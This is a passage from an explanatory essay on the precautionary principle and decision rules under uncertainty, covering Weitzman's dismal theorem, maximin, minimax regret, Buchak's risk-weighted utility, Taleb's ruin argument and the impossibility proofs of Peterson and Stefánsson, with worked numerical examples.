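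In this model, irreversibility on its own always favours caution, but the other effects can outweigh it. Gollier and Treich therefore say in *Option Value and Precaution* that the case for precaution based on irreversibility has "a weak economic basis". Their doubts apply mainly to hazards that build up gradually, like greenhouse gases, where society keeps adjusting how much it uses. Option value is a clearer guide when the choice is all or nothing, as in the table above.

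### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

In the examples with a single catastrophe worth −10,000, only the average probability mattered. Real threats have a range of possible outcomes, and uncertainty about how widely those outcomes are spread can greatly raise the average probability of the worst ones.

Suppose future warming follows a bell curve centred on 3 degrees, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.5 degrees. The chance of warming above 10 degrees is then about one in 650,000. Now suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 2 degrees. It is still 1.5 on average, but the chance of exceeding 10 degrees rises to about one in 8,600, because the wider curve adds much more probability above 10 degrees than the narrower one removes.

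The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took this idea much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), arguing that the possibility of extreme damage could dominate a cost-benefit analysis of climate change. His argument, known as the *dismal theorem*, concerns distributions with *fat tails*, in which probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme.

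Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and calls future consumption *C*, after subtracting climate damage. He works with its natural logarithm, *Y* = ln *C*, which is zero if people consume as much as they do now and becomes more and more negative as they approach having nothing. An extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have less. In his model its value to people in the future is

*C*^(−*η*) = e^(−*ηY*),

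where *η* is their relative risk aversion. If *η* is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. There is no upper limit to this value as consumption approaches zero.

He then works out how much consumption people today should give up to provide one guaranteed extra unit in the future. The answer is the average of e^(−*ηY*) over all values of *Y*, multiplied by a discount factor for time. If *Y* follows a bell curve with a known mean and spread, this average is finite, and economists have used the resulting formula in thousands of articles and books.

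But nobody knows the spread, so Weitzman assumes that people must estimate it from a finite number of observations, *n*. They start from a prior belief that favours no particular scale, with a number *k* standing for the strength of their prior knowledge. Once they average over all the spreads that remain possible, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails. For very negative values of *Y*, the probability density shrinks roughly in proportion to

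1 / |*Y*|^(*n* + *k*).

The average therefore multiplies a value that grows exponentially as *Y* falls by a probability that shrinks only as a power, so the product eventually grows without limit and the average is infinite. If *η* is 2 and *n* + *k* is 10, the product is about 0.05 at *Y* = −10 and about 23,000 at *Y* = −20. With more data, the product would start growing at a lower *Y*, but no finite amount of data would prevent the growth. Taken literally, the result means that people today should give up almost everything they have to guarantee a little consumption in the future.

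The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Risk aversion must stay above zero at every level of consumption, the data must leave the spread uncertain, and there must be no limit to how far consumption might fall. The last assumption is the least plausible. At *Y* = −10, people would consume about 1/22,000 of what they consume today, and they would have starved long before that. Broome objects that humans are "a finite species living on a finite planet", so there must be a limit to how bad anything that happens here can be.

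Weitzman accepted that a usable analysis needs a limit. He proposed a figure like the "value of a statistical life", but for the end of civilisation or the natural world. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Weitzman's proposal removes the infinity, but the recommended policy then depends heavily on a figure that nobody knows how to set.

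William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, argued that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion (Nordhaus 2010). According to *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft (Rendall 2017), he also thought that a climate catastrophe would require an unlikely combination of an unusually sensitive climate, unusually severe damage, and governments that were unusually complacent as the danger became obvious. Nordhaus also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about countless other infinitely bad possibilities.

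The last objection refutes the literal version. As Rendall explains, if a catastrophe were infinitely bad, any chance of it would make an option infinitely bad. High emissions might ruin the planet, but cutting them might conceivably cause a depression, bring militarist governments to power and end in nuclear war. Both policies would then have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation could not rank them. If the losses are enormous but finite, probabilities matter again, and high emissions are much more likely to lead to disaster. It is harder to decide how far to follow expected value when the probability is tiny and the harm vast.

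Nordhaus's point about complacency has some force, but Weitzman had partly anticipated it by arguing that the climate responds so slowly to emissions that governments might see the danger too late to stop it. His own probabilities were weak, though, and he called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He drew on 22 published studies and added an allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing ground. If carbon dioxide and similar gases doubled, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10 degrees at 5 per cent and above 20 degrees at 1 per cent.

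Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular formalism. He also offered a more everyday argument, which Rendall quotes. If one adviser tells you that houses like yours hardly ever burn down, and another, equally credible, tells you to insure fully, it would be foolish to choose between them by flipping a coin.

Rendall gives a similar example, in which two advisers estimate the annual risk of a fire. The more credible one, who has a 60 per cent chance of being right, puts it at one in 10,000, and the other puts it at one in 1,000. The weighted average is 4.6 in 10,000, so $500,000 of cover is worth about $230 a year. It is worth buying at $200, although it would be worth only $50 on the more credible adviser's estimate alone. This reasoning doesn't assume infinite losses, and it seems to be the part of Weitzman's argument that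 best withstands criticism. An economist who uses only the most credible model, or cuts off the tail of the distribution for convenience, may recommend much too little precaution.

### Is the principle then redundant?

If expected-value reasoning already requires all this, the precautionary principle may add nothing. Tomasik argues along these lines in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in only one preliminary study. The study of pesticide A suggests that it probably causes cancer, while the study of pesticide B finds no such sign. A regulator who assumes the worst about anything unproven would spend as much on controlling B as on controlling A. Tomasik thinks it is more useful to guess that A has a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and B a 0.4 chance, even though the numbers are rough.

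He admits that he is criticizing a crude version of the principle, and he isn't against caution. He thinks expected-value reasoning favors going slowly with a radically new technology such as molecular nanotechnology. If it worked, people could enjoy the benefits for billions of years, so they would lose little by a short delay, whereas a mistake might do permanent damage. On this view, following a precautionary principle can at best lead to the same decisions as maximizing expected value.

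The economist John Quiggin replies that analysts never have the complete calculation. In *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty* (2004), he proposes the *incompleteness hypothesis*, which is that every formal model omits something relevant, that the omissions generally make its estimates too optimistic, and that the errors are larger for poorly understood problems. Analysts who simply choose the option with the highest estimated value will therefore tend to favour the options they understand least.

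One of his examples is the Rasmussen report, a 1970s study of reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its team traced the sequences of failures that might lead to an accident, and put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The team had considered that general type of accident, but not the particular chain of problems, which included operator mistakes. That same year, Nordhaus re-estimated the risk from the overall record of accidents. His best guess was about 2,000 fatal accidents per million reactor-years, compared with 32 in the report.

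That is a difference of about 60 times. If the engineers in the earlier example had underestimated the risk by a similar factor, their estimate of one in ten thousand should have been about six in a thousand, well above break-even. Weitzman similarly thought that the standard models in climate economics very likely failed to account for large impacts with small probabilities. An unquantified disaster usually enters a cost-benefit analysis as zero, or as a sentence in the discussion that does not affect the total.

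Quiggin concludes that the precautionary principle should be a check on formal analysis rather than another formula within it. He compares it to engineering, where designers calculate the best trade-off between cost and failure, then add a safety margin based on experience. Advocates of a risky innovation should likewise have to do more than show that it is the better option in a model. He rejects any demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt, which would make sense only if nature were trying to hurt us.

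Rendall offers a different reason to keep a separate rule. He defends the philosopher Hans Jonas's advice to give well-grounded warnings of doom priority over hopes, but as a practical rule for people who care about consequences. They may get better results by ruling out gambles with humanity's survival than by recalculating each time and risking being talked into a bad bet. He would limit the rule to a few threats with well-understood causes, such as runaway climate change and nuclear war, because otherwise it could forbid almost anything.

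Both replies have limits. Quiggin argues from examples and doesn't survey how often official analyses have been too optimistic. Analysts can also leave out benefits, such as uses of a technology nobody has thought of yet. His argument favours the status quo only if people understand the status quo better than the alternative. He thinks this is roughly true of traditional breeding compared with genetic engineering. For climate change he presumes against the status quo, because the effects of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere are more uncertain than those of cutting emissions.

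A defender of expected value can also accept nearly everything Quiggin says. If models of unfamiliar hazards are usually too optimistic, a good analyst should raise the estimated probability of disaster and then maximise expected value. In theory, that would make the precautionary principle unnecessary. But someone has to decide how large the correction should be, with little evidence about what the model has left out, and an analyst whose client wants the project to go ahead will be tempted to make it small.

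## Decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case

Many defenders of precaution think expected-value reasoning is not cautious enough, especially when the probabilities are unknown. They have proposed several rules that give bad outcomes more weight. The earlier example is useful for testing these rules. Going ahead is worth +10 if all goes well and −10,000 if catastrophe follows, while holding back is worth 0, so holding back has the higher expected value once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about one in a thousand.

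### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Someone who follows maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. The worst outcome of going ahead is −10,000 and the worst outcome of holding back is 0, so they hold back. They only need to rank the outcomes, without probabilities or exact values. But they would also hold back if success were worth a billion, or if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion.

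The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder example. One option is worth 7 in the good scenario and 6 in the bad one, and the other is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This choice would be absurd if the bad scenario had only a 1 per cent chance.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defended maximin in 2006 only under four conditions, based on criteria suggested by John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, and they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes they consider must be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

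In the going-ahead example, much depends on whether people care about the +10. They might not if it stands for a slightly cheaper cosmetic, but they would if it stands for a vaccine. Aldred (2013) interpreted this condition as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. People risk death in a car crash to get to the cinema, which makes that seem too strong, but Gardiner could reply that drivers have a fair idea of the odds, so his first condition isn't met.

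Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe and costs very little, most rules will recommend it, so the case gives little guidance for when the precaution is expensive or might fail. Sunstein similarly complains that real environmental policy usually involves hard trade-offs. The objection is largely right, but Gardiner's conditions still help locate disagreements. Gardiner thinks people who argue about climate policy are really arguing about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable.

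Maximin also doesn't always favour holding back. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, concluded that precaution has to apply equally to the dangers of acting and of not acting. Suppose that abandoning the project might leave a country defenceless against a disease, an outcome valued at −10,001. Maximin would then favour going ahead, because the worst outcome of doing so, at −10,000, is one unit better. Hansson added that anyone who uses the rule must exclude far-fetched scenarios, and that it is difficult to find a principled way to decide which ones to exclude.

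### The dying lake

Hansson also devised an example in which two supposedly precautionary rules disagree. A lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, others think the lake will recover anyway, and a third group thinks it will die whatever anyone does. Everyone agrees that the iron will do some harm to land animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake is worth −12 and the harm to the animals −5, the outcomes are:

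| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

(The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the first figure as 5, but its later calculations require −5.)

The worst outcome of adding iron is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. *Minimax regret* selects the option with the smaller maximum regret, where the regret of an outcome is how far it falls short of the best that the authorities could have achieved in the same circumstances. If they do nothing and the iron would have saved the lake, their regret is 7. If they add iron and it turns out to be useless, their regret is 5, so this rule favours adding the iron.

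Hansson prefers maximin, because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret, because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. They also found that this rule can favour a precaution that might not work, if the damage without it would be large enough. Steel replies that the precautionary principle cannot be identical to both rules, because they contradict each other.

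By expected value, adding the iron to the lake is worth doing if the first group of scientists has more than a five-in-twelve chance of being right, since the iron always costs 5 and gains 12 only if they are. Maximin rejects the iron because the lake might be doomed anyway. Minimax regret favours it even if hardly any scientist believes it will work. In practice, the authorities would probably have some idea which group was more credible, and it would be strange not to use it.

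Maximin and minimax regret both favour holding back in the going-ahead example, where going ahead could lead to a regret of 10,000 and holding back to a regret of only 10. But if success were worth 20,000, minimax regret would favour going ahead even with a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* questions whether any single decision rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and the lake example is a good reason to share that doubt.

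### When only a range of probabilities is available

Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses partial knowledge of probabilities. Suppose again that the probability of catastrophe lies between zero and 1 per cent. The expected value of going ahead is 10 at the bottom of the range and about −90 at the top. A very cautious person could judge each option by its lowest expected value, and would hold back. This rule is less extreme than ordinary maximin. If the top of the range were 0.01 per cent, the lowest expected value of going ahead would be about +9 and the same person would go ahead, while someone following maximin would still hold back.

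A less cautious person could give some weight to the better estimates too. Economists call one such rule *α-maxmin*. The chooser gives a weight *α* to the worst expected value and the remaining weight, 1 − *α*, to the best. For the project, this gives

*α* × (−90.1) + (1 − *α*) × 10 = 10 − 100.1*α*.

Holding back is better once *α*, the weight on the worst estimate, exceeds about 0.1. If success were worth 50 instead of 10, *α* would have to exceed about 0.5.

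In *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Farber (2012) proposed this rule as the "α-precautionary principle", for use when decision-makers cannot quantify a risk. They would answer three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic or pessimistic should they be in balancing the two? Farber thinks that politicians and the public can understand these questions, and that the questions present the main value judgements to the officials who should make them.

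He applies the principle to climate change. If the worst case would cost a trillion dollars, the best case would cost nothing and *α* is 0.5, it is worth spending up to $500 billion to avoid the risk. He then tries an extremely optimistic *α* of 0.01, supposing that warming might either bring a benefit of $1 trillion or destroy the world economy, at a cost of $1,000 trillion. The weighted loss is still about $9 trillion.

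Farber's last calculation contains a slip. He values the world economy, counting future consumption, at 10¹⁶ dollars, which is $10,000 trillion rather than $1,000 trillion. The corrected loss is about $99 trillion, well above the $60.5 trillion he gives for a year's world output. This strengthens his case for action, but it also shows how much the answer depends on the worst-case figure, however optimistic the chooser is.

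Farber reaches a different conclusion about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles. Researchers had found that some of these particles damaged the lungs of mice and the brains of fish. But the technology might lead to new cancer treatments and universal access to clean water. Because the best case is so good, he recommends safety research and limits on public exposure rather than a halt to development.

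It can be hard to tell whether someone who uses α-maxmin is being cautious or simply has a view about the probability. For the project, an *α* of 0.5 gives the same answer as assuming that the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent. The difference appears when different estimates are worst for different options. If an urn holds black and yellow balls in unknown proportions, a very pessimistic person would value a bet on black as if there were no black balls and a bet on yellow as if there were no yellow ones. No single estimate of the proportions could justify both valuations. Many people dislike bets with unknown odds (*ambiguity aversion*), but this doesn't establish that a government should too.

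Someone also has to choose the range and set *α*. If the top of the range were 2 per cent instead of 1, giving the worst estimate only a twentieth of the weight would be enough to stop the project. Farber suggests that officials could develop norms through experience, study how people handle ambiguity, or follow a benchmark from a central agency. Each would make decisions more consistent, but norms and a benchmark would leave much of the choice to officials.

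### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. A person gets only one career, for instance, so it is no comfort that a gamble would turn out well on average. Under her rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the possible outcomes.

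The calculation in Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, starts from the worst outcome, which the chooser is sure to do at least as well as. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much. If the outcomes from worst to best are *x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ*, and *qᵢ* is the probability of getting *xᵢ* or better, the value of an option is

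*u*(*x₁*) + *r*(*q₂*) × [*u*(*x₂*) − *u*(*x₁*)] + … + *r*(*qₙ*) × [*u*(*xₙ*) − *u*(*xₙ₋₁*)].

Here *u* measures how much each outcome matters to the chooser, and *r* is the *risk function*, which never decreases as *r* goes from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², uncertain good outcomes get less weight, and the worst outcome gets correspondingly more.

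Buchak illustrates this with a choice between law school and music school. Law school offers a 99 per cent chance of a career worth 1, and music school a 10 per cent chance of a career worth 10. Failure in either is worth 0. The expected utilities are almost equal, at 0.99 and 1. With *r*(*q*) = *q*², law school is worth about 0.98 and music school only 0.1, because a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 1 per cent.

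The same risk function makes much less difference to the project. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the value of going ahead is

−10,000 + 10,010 × (1 − *p*)².

This is zero when *p* is about 0.0005, or one in two thousand, so the break-even probability has only halved. Squaring a probability of 0.999 gives about 0.998, so a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe gets about twice its usual weight. A person who seems very cautious about careers may therefore be only slightly more cautious about rare disasters than an expected-value maximiser.

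Buchak speculates that the most cautious reasonable person might give the worse half of the possibilities about five times as much weight as the better half. The function *r*(*q*) = *q*^2.5 comes close to this and gives a break-even probability of about one in 2,500. But another function that fits her description could give the worst thousandth of the possibilities 1 per cent of the weight, which would lower the break-even probability to about one in 10,000. Most choices reveal little about how much weight a person gives to such extreme possibilities, although a policy on catastrophe depends most on that weight.

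Buchak's rule avoids some problems with the precautionary principle. It has no sudden threshold at which a harm becomes "serious", and it always counts the costs of precaution. If *r* keeps rising as *q* does, the rule also satisfies the principles of choice that Martin Peterson used to prove the precautionary principle inconsistent. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's result to cases with deeply uncertain probabilities or incommensurable values. Buchak leaves open how groups should apply her rule when probabilities are imprecise.

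### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, a government needs some way to decide which to use. Buchak illustrates the problem with two climate policies. An "industrious" policy carries a 5 per cent chance of drastic warming, while a "precautionary" policy cuts the chance to 1 per cent. Drastic warming would be worth −10,000 to future people and −1,000 to people alive today. If it doesn't happen, the industrious policy is worth 500 to everyone and the precautionary policy is worth 0. Her formula gives these values:

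| Whose attitude | Industrious policy | Precautionary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Future people, expected utility | −25 | −100 |
| Future people, *r*(*q*) = *q*² | −524 | −199 |
| Future people, *r*(*q*) = *q*^2.5 | −764 | −248 |
| Present people, expected utility | 425 | −10 |

Future people would prefer the industrious policy if they maximise expected utility, but the precautionary one if they are more cautious. Because nobody can ask them, Buchak proposes the *Risk Principle*, which is that when we decide for someone, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know that the person has a different one. Since future people are numerous and would suffer most from the warming, she concludes that climate policy should be very cautious.

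Buchak argues that if the warming happens, a future person might complain that they would have given more weight to avoiding it. That complaint would be unreasonable if the government had already given the danger as much weight as any reasonable person would. She compares this to a carpool. A driver who discovers broken seatbelts should get the passengers' permission before driving without fixing them, but doesn't need permission to fix them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

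People can also complain about excessive caution. Someone made poorer by precautions against a disaster that was never going to happen has lost something too. Buchak admits she doesn't know why the two complaints should differ, and relies on the fact that we usually treat caution as the default. But caution may seem like the default in the carpool example only because a short delay does so little harm. If the delay would make a passenger miss an organ transplant, the driver should probably ask before choosing either option. Buchak's formula would count the missed transplant as a serious harm, but the passenger might still object to the driver defaulting to extreme caution.

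The principle also depends on how much we must know about people before dropping the presumption. Buchak says her proposed limit is far more cautious than most people are, so a government following it might often choose policies that most people affected would have rejected. She would accept good enough evidence of a group's typical attitude to risk, but doubts we have it for future people. But governments already assume that future people will want food and health because people want them now, and it isn't obvious that attitudes to risk are much harder to predict.

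Even if we accept the principle, the result depends on which function we assign to future people and on how many of them there are. Suppose that present people maximise expected utility, that the two groups are equally large, and that we add up how strongly each prefers its policy. (Buchak doesn't commit to adding them up this way.) The precautionary policy then wins if we assign future people the function *q*^2.5. With *q*², the industrious policy wins unless future people outnumber present people by about a third. They probably will over the next two centuries, but the case for the precautionary policy is less secure than the principle suggests.

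Buchak's argument combines the two readings of precaution. She offers a rule for choosing between options, but justifies it by the objections that people exposed to a risk could reasonably raise. The principle also gives a reason to consult people where possible. A government that imposes a risk on people alive today can find out what they think of it, and would then have to use their attitudes instead of the presumption.

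### Repeated risks and ruin

Buchak points out that attitudes to risk matter less when a gamble is repeated. Someone offered either $4 or a coin flip for $10 might take the $4. But over a thousand rounds, the flips will almost certainly average about $5, so nearly everyone would prefer them. Repetition has the opposite effect if one bad result ends the game.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call such a result *ruin*. A gambler who has lost everything cannot return to the table, and an extinct species cannot recover. If the chance of ruin is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is

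0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The chance of surviving 10,000 years is only about one in 22,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They also argue that the harm from ruin is effectively infinite because it lasts forever, so no benefit can justify even a tiny chance of it. If the −10,000 in the example stands for ruin, they would choose not to act, whatever the probability.

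They are right that small risks add up, and an official who approves each one separately can easily miss this. But ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If it started at 0.1 per cent and shrank by 1 per cent of itself every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 90 per cent. The risk from an experiment that nobody repeats doesn't accumulate either. An analyst could also avoid the official's mistake by calculating the expected value of the whole series, so the arithmetic alone doesn't require a new rule.

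The claim that ruin is infinitely bad has the same weakness as the literal version of Weitzman's dismal theorem, because it gives no way to rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin. A technology that might destroy civilisation might also protect it from an asteroid or a pandemic, and it would then matter a great deal which danger was more likely.

Taleb and colleagues restrict their principle to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. They think nuclear accidents are comparatively local and well understood, so ordinary risk management can deal with them. They recommend severe limits on genetically modified organisms, which they believe could do global harm. They also treat some natural risks as practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years.

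This makes the principle usable, but it shifts most of the argument to what counts as a genuine risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues think scientists can determine this by studying how harm might spread, without predicting the particular harm or calculating its probability. That is plausible for an infectious disease, where the means of spreading is clear. But a critic could accept all their mathematics and still deny that a new crop has any realistic way of causing global ruin.

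### Steel's proportionality test

Steel tries to formulate the precautionary principle so that it doesn't forbid the precautions it recommends. A common suggestion is to ignore dangers that don't meet a minimum standard of evidence. Steel thinks this is inadequate, because a precaution's harmful effects may meet the same standard as the danger it is supposed to prevent.

Steel instead requires precautions to be *proportional*, which involves two tests. A precaution is *consistent* if the version of the principle that justifies it doesn't also count against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war in those circumstances, the principle cannot justify the war.

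According to Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, Steel favours a version that phases out or significantly restricts an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to catastrophe. In the going-ahead example, a regulator would first ask whether such a mechanism could produce the −10,000 outcome. If so, the regulator would check that no plausible mechanism links holding back to a catastrophe, and then look for the cheapest restriction that deals with the danger. The regulator would not need a probability at any stage.

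This works well if holding back is safe. But suppose that going ahead has a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe and holding back has a one-in-a-million chance of an equally bad one, both through plausible mechanisms. Holding back then fails the consistency test, even though it is ten thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe. Steel treats the conditions as adjustable, so he can respond by choosing a version with a stricter knowledge condition. However, if the regulator makes the condition stricter because one catastrophe is much more likely than the other, the decision depends on likelihood again.

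Boyer finds Steel's account convincing overall, but wishes Steel had explained how it relates to ordinary risk aversion and whether it extends naturally to cases where the probabilities are known. He also points out that Steel's historical evidence concerns health and environmental catastrophes, whereas Steel applies the principle more widely, even to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Because Steel defends a family of versions of the principle, someone still has to make the value judgements needed to choose one.

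## Proofs and puzzles that count against precautionary rules

Steel's consistency test is one answer to the best-known objection to the precautionary principle, that a strong version forbids everything. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts mild versions such as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. He objects to a rule that calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk, so he argues in a longer paper, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), that the strong version "leads in no directions at all".

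### The paralysis objection

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, keeping a limit of 50 parts per billion might have caused more than 100 deaths a year. Lowering the limit to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. A cautious regulator seems bound to choose the stricter limit, but that limit might also cause deaths, because expensive regulation makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. The studies Sunstein cites estimate one death for every $7 million to $50 million spent, which could mean as many as 30 deaths a year from the stricter limit. Officials also worried that higher costs would drive people to contaminated private wells.

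Sunstein doesn't vouch for any of these estimates, but his argument requires only that the risk be possible, because a regulator who must act on every possible risk has to act on this one too. He finds the same conflict in drug approval, where long testing protects people from unsafe medicines but keeps effective ones from patients who need them.

The arsenic figures also support a reply. Losing 100 lives is worse than losing 30, so a regulator who compares the two worst cases can still choose. The regulator is stuck only if every possible harm counts equally, however small or poorly supported. Defenders of precaution can avoid this by setting a harm condition and a knowledge condition. If the harm must be catastrophic, neither side of the arsenic dispute qualifies, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can settle it. Sunstein's version requires only minimal scientific plausibility, and a stricter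 knowledge condition would exclude dangers with hardly any evidence behind them. Steel's test then rules out any precaution that the same version of the principle also counts against.

Together these conditions remove most of the conflict, but partly by leaving out some harms. Patients who die waiting for a medicine die one at a time, and regulators may never regard their deaths as a catastrophe. Like Steel's test, the conditions also fail when both options could plausibly be catastrophic, as with nuclear power and coal. Sunstein thinks a principle that weighed the risks on each side would be sensible, but substantially different from the precautionary principle.

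He also considers the practical defence that officials tend to neglect distant environmental dangers and that a one-sided principle corrects this bias. He accepts that this sometimes works. But officials may also neglect people who would lose from precaution, such as those in poor countries who would benefit from genetically modified crops.

### Peterson's theorem

A version of the principle that avoids paralysis might still conflict with other requirements for a sensible decision rule. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) examines a proof of such a conflict that the philosopher Martin Peterson published in 2006. Peterson began with a requirement that he thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject. Suppose two acts could lead to equally bad "fatal" outcomes, meaning outcomes bad enough to call for precaution, and neither outcome is negligibly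 unlikely. We should then prefer the act less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, provided the difference in likelihood is large enough. Applying this requirement takes a judgement about which outcome is likelier, but no numerical probabilities.

Peterson added three conditions. *Dominance* requires that we not prefer one act to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens. *Total order* requires that we can rank any two acts, and that if we prefer A to B and B to C, we also prefer A to C. *Archimedes* requires that if a good outcome becomes less likely and a mediocre one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of the fatal outcome would exactly make up for it. He proved that no rule can meet all these requirements, and concluded that the precautionary principle cannot be a rule for choosing what to do.

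Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but disputes its premises. He argues that precaution rests on the idea that some outcomes are so bad that even enormous benefits don't justify risking them. Anyone who believes this has already rejected the trade-offs in Archimedes, so we should expect precaution to conflict with that condition. Steel makes a narrower objection to the same condition. If people can only sort evidence into rough classes such as "some" and "strong", they can't say which change in one likelihood would exactly offset a change in another.

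Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's first requirement depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant that a team can repair in two ways. Method Y would kill the team in one situation, with a 10 per cent chance, while method X would kill them in any of five other situations, each with a 4 per cent chance, for a total of 20 per cent. Someone following Peterson's requirement would compare 10 per cent with 4 and choose X, even though it is twice as dangerous overall.

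### When small increases in risk may be ignored

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, avoids most of these objections by proving a similar result from weaker assumptions. He considers only cases in which each option has a single possible catastrophe, so the problem of the leaking plant doesn't arise. If the precautionary principle gives bad advice even in these simple cases, he argues, there is something wrong with the general principle. He also drops dominance and assumes four things:

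- If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely, we should prefer the safer option.
- Some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of catastrophe can be *at least* made up for by a better chance of some ordinary benefit.
- If we like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, we like A at least as much as C. This is *transitivity*.
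- It is possible to raise the likelihood of a catastrophe by enough to count as "sufficient", unless it was almost certain already.

The second assumption is weaker than Peterson's because it does not require anyone to find an exact balance. Most people seem to accept it in practice. Stefánsson's example is research on artificial intelligence, which most people support for its benefits even when they know that some scholars warn of catastrophe.

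Stefánsson proved that no decision rule can satisfy all four. Suppose that policy 0 carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and that there are 1,000 further policies, each adding 0.001 percentage points of risk and some extra benefit to the one before. Policy 1,000 therefore carries a 2 per cent chance. Suppose also that an increase of 0.001 points is small enough to accept for the extra benefit, but an increase of a full point is large enough to call for precaution.

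The government then prefers policy 1 to policy 0, policy 2 to policy 1, and so on up to policy 1,000. By transitivity, it should like policy 1,000 at least as much as policy 0. But if it compares those two directly, the difference is a full point and it must prefer policy 0, so its preferences are circular. If it would pay a little for each switch to a policy it prefers, it could pay 1,001 times and end up back at policy 0.

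An analyst who maximises expected value doesn't have this problem, because they count every increase in risk. If catastrophe has a value of −10,000, the added risk from each step lowers expected value by 0.1, and the analyst takes the step only if its extra benefit is larger. Over 1,000 steps, the added risk lowers expected value by 100, but the benefits total more than 100. A defender of precaution could try to avoid the problem by accepting smaller and smaller increases, so that the total never reaches a full percentage point. This would in effect set a ceiling on the total risk, which leads to a different difficulty.

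### When all risk below a threshold may be ignored

Suppose the government sets such a ceiling. Whenever one option has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and another doesn't, it chooses the safer one. It judges options below the ceiling by their ordinary costs and benefits. This avoids the circle, but the government can no longer judge policies one at a time.

Suppose 20 useful pesticides each have a separate 0.01 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe. Each is well below the ceiling, so a regulator who considers them individually will approve them all. Together they carry a risk of about 0.2 per cent, so a regulator who considers the whole set must prefer having none of them. The two decisions conflict even though the pesticides don't interact.

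Stefánsson calls the requirement that fails here *sub-alternative dominance*. If we divide two alternatives into matching parts and prefer the first alternative in every part, we should prefer it as a whole. For example, someone who prefers Boston to Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston. The requirement applies only when the parts don't affect one another. A person might reasonably want a few drinks on any particular evening but not want to drink every evening, because the effects build up.

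To avoid the conflict, a regulator would have to consider together every chemical anyone will ever propose, which is impossible. They could keep a running total instead, but would then have to reject the eleventh pesticide even if it was as safe as the first and much more useful. Expected value gives roughly the same answer either way. Each pesticide adds an expected loss of 1, so it is worth approving if its benefits exceed that, whether or not the regulator has approved others.

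### What the proofs leave open

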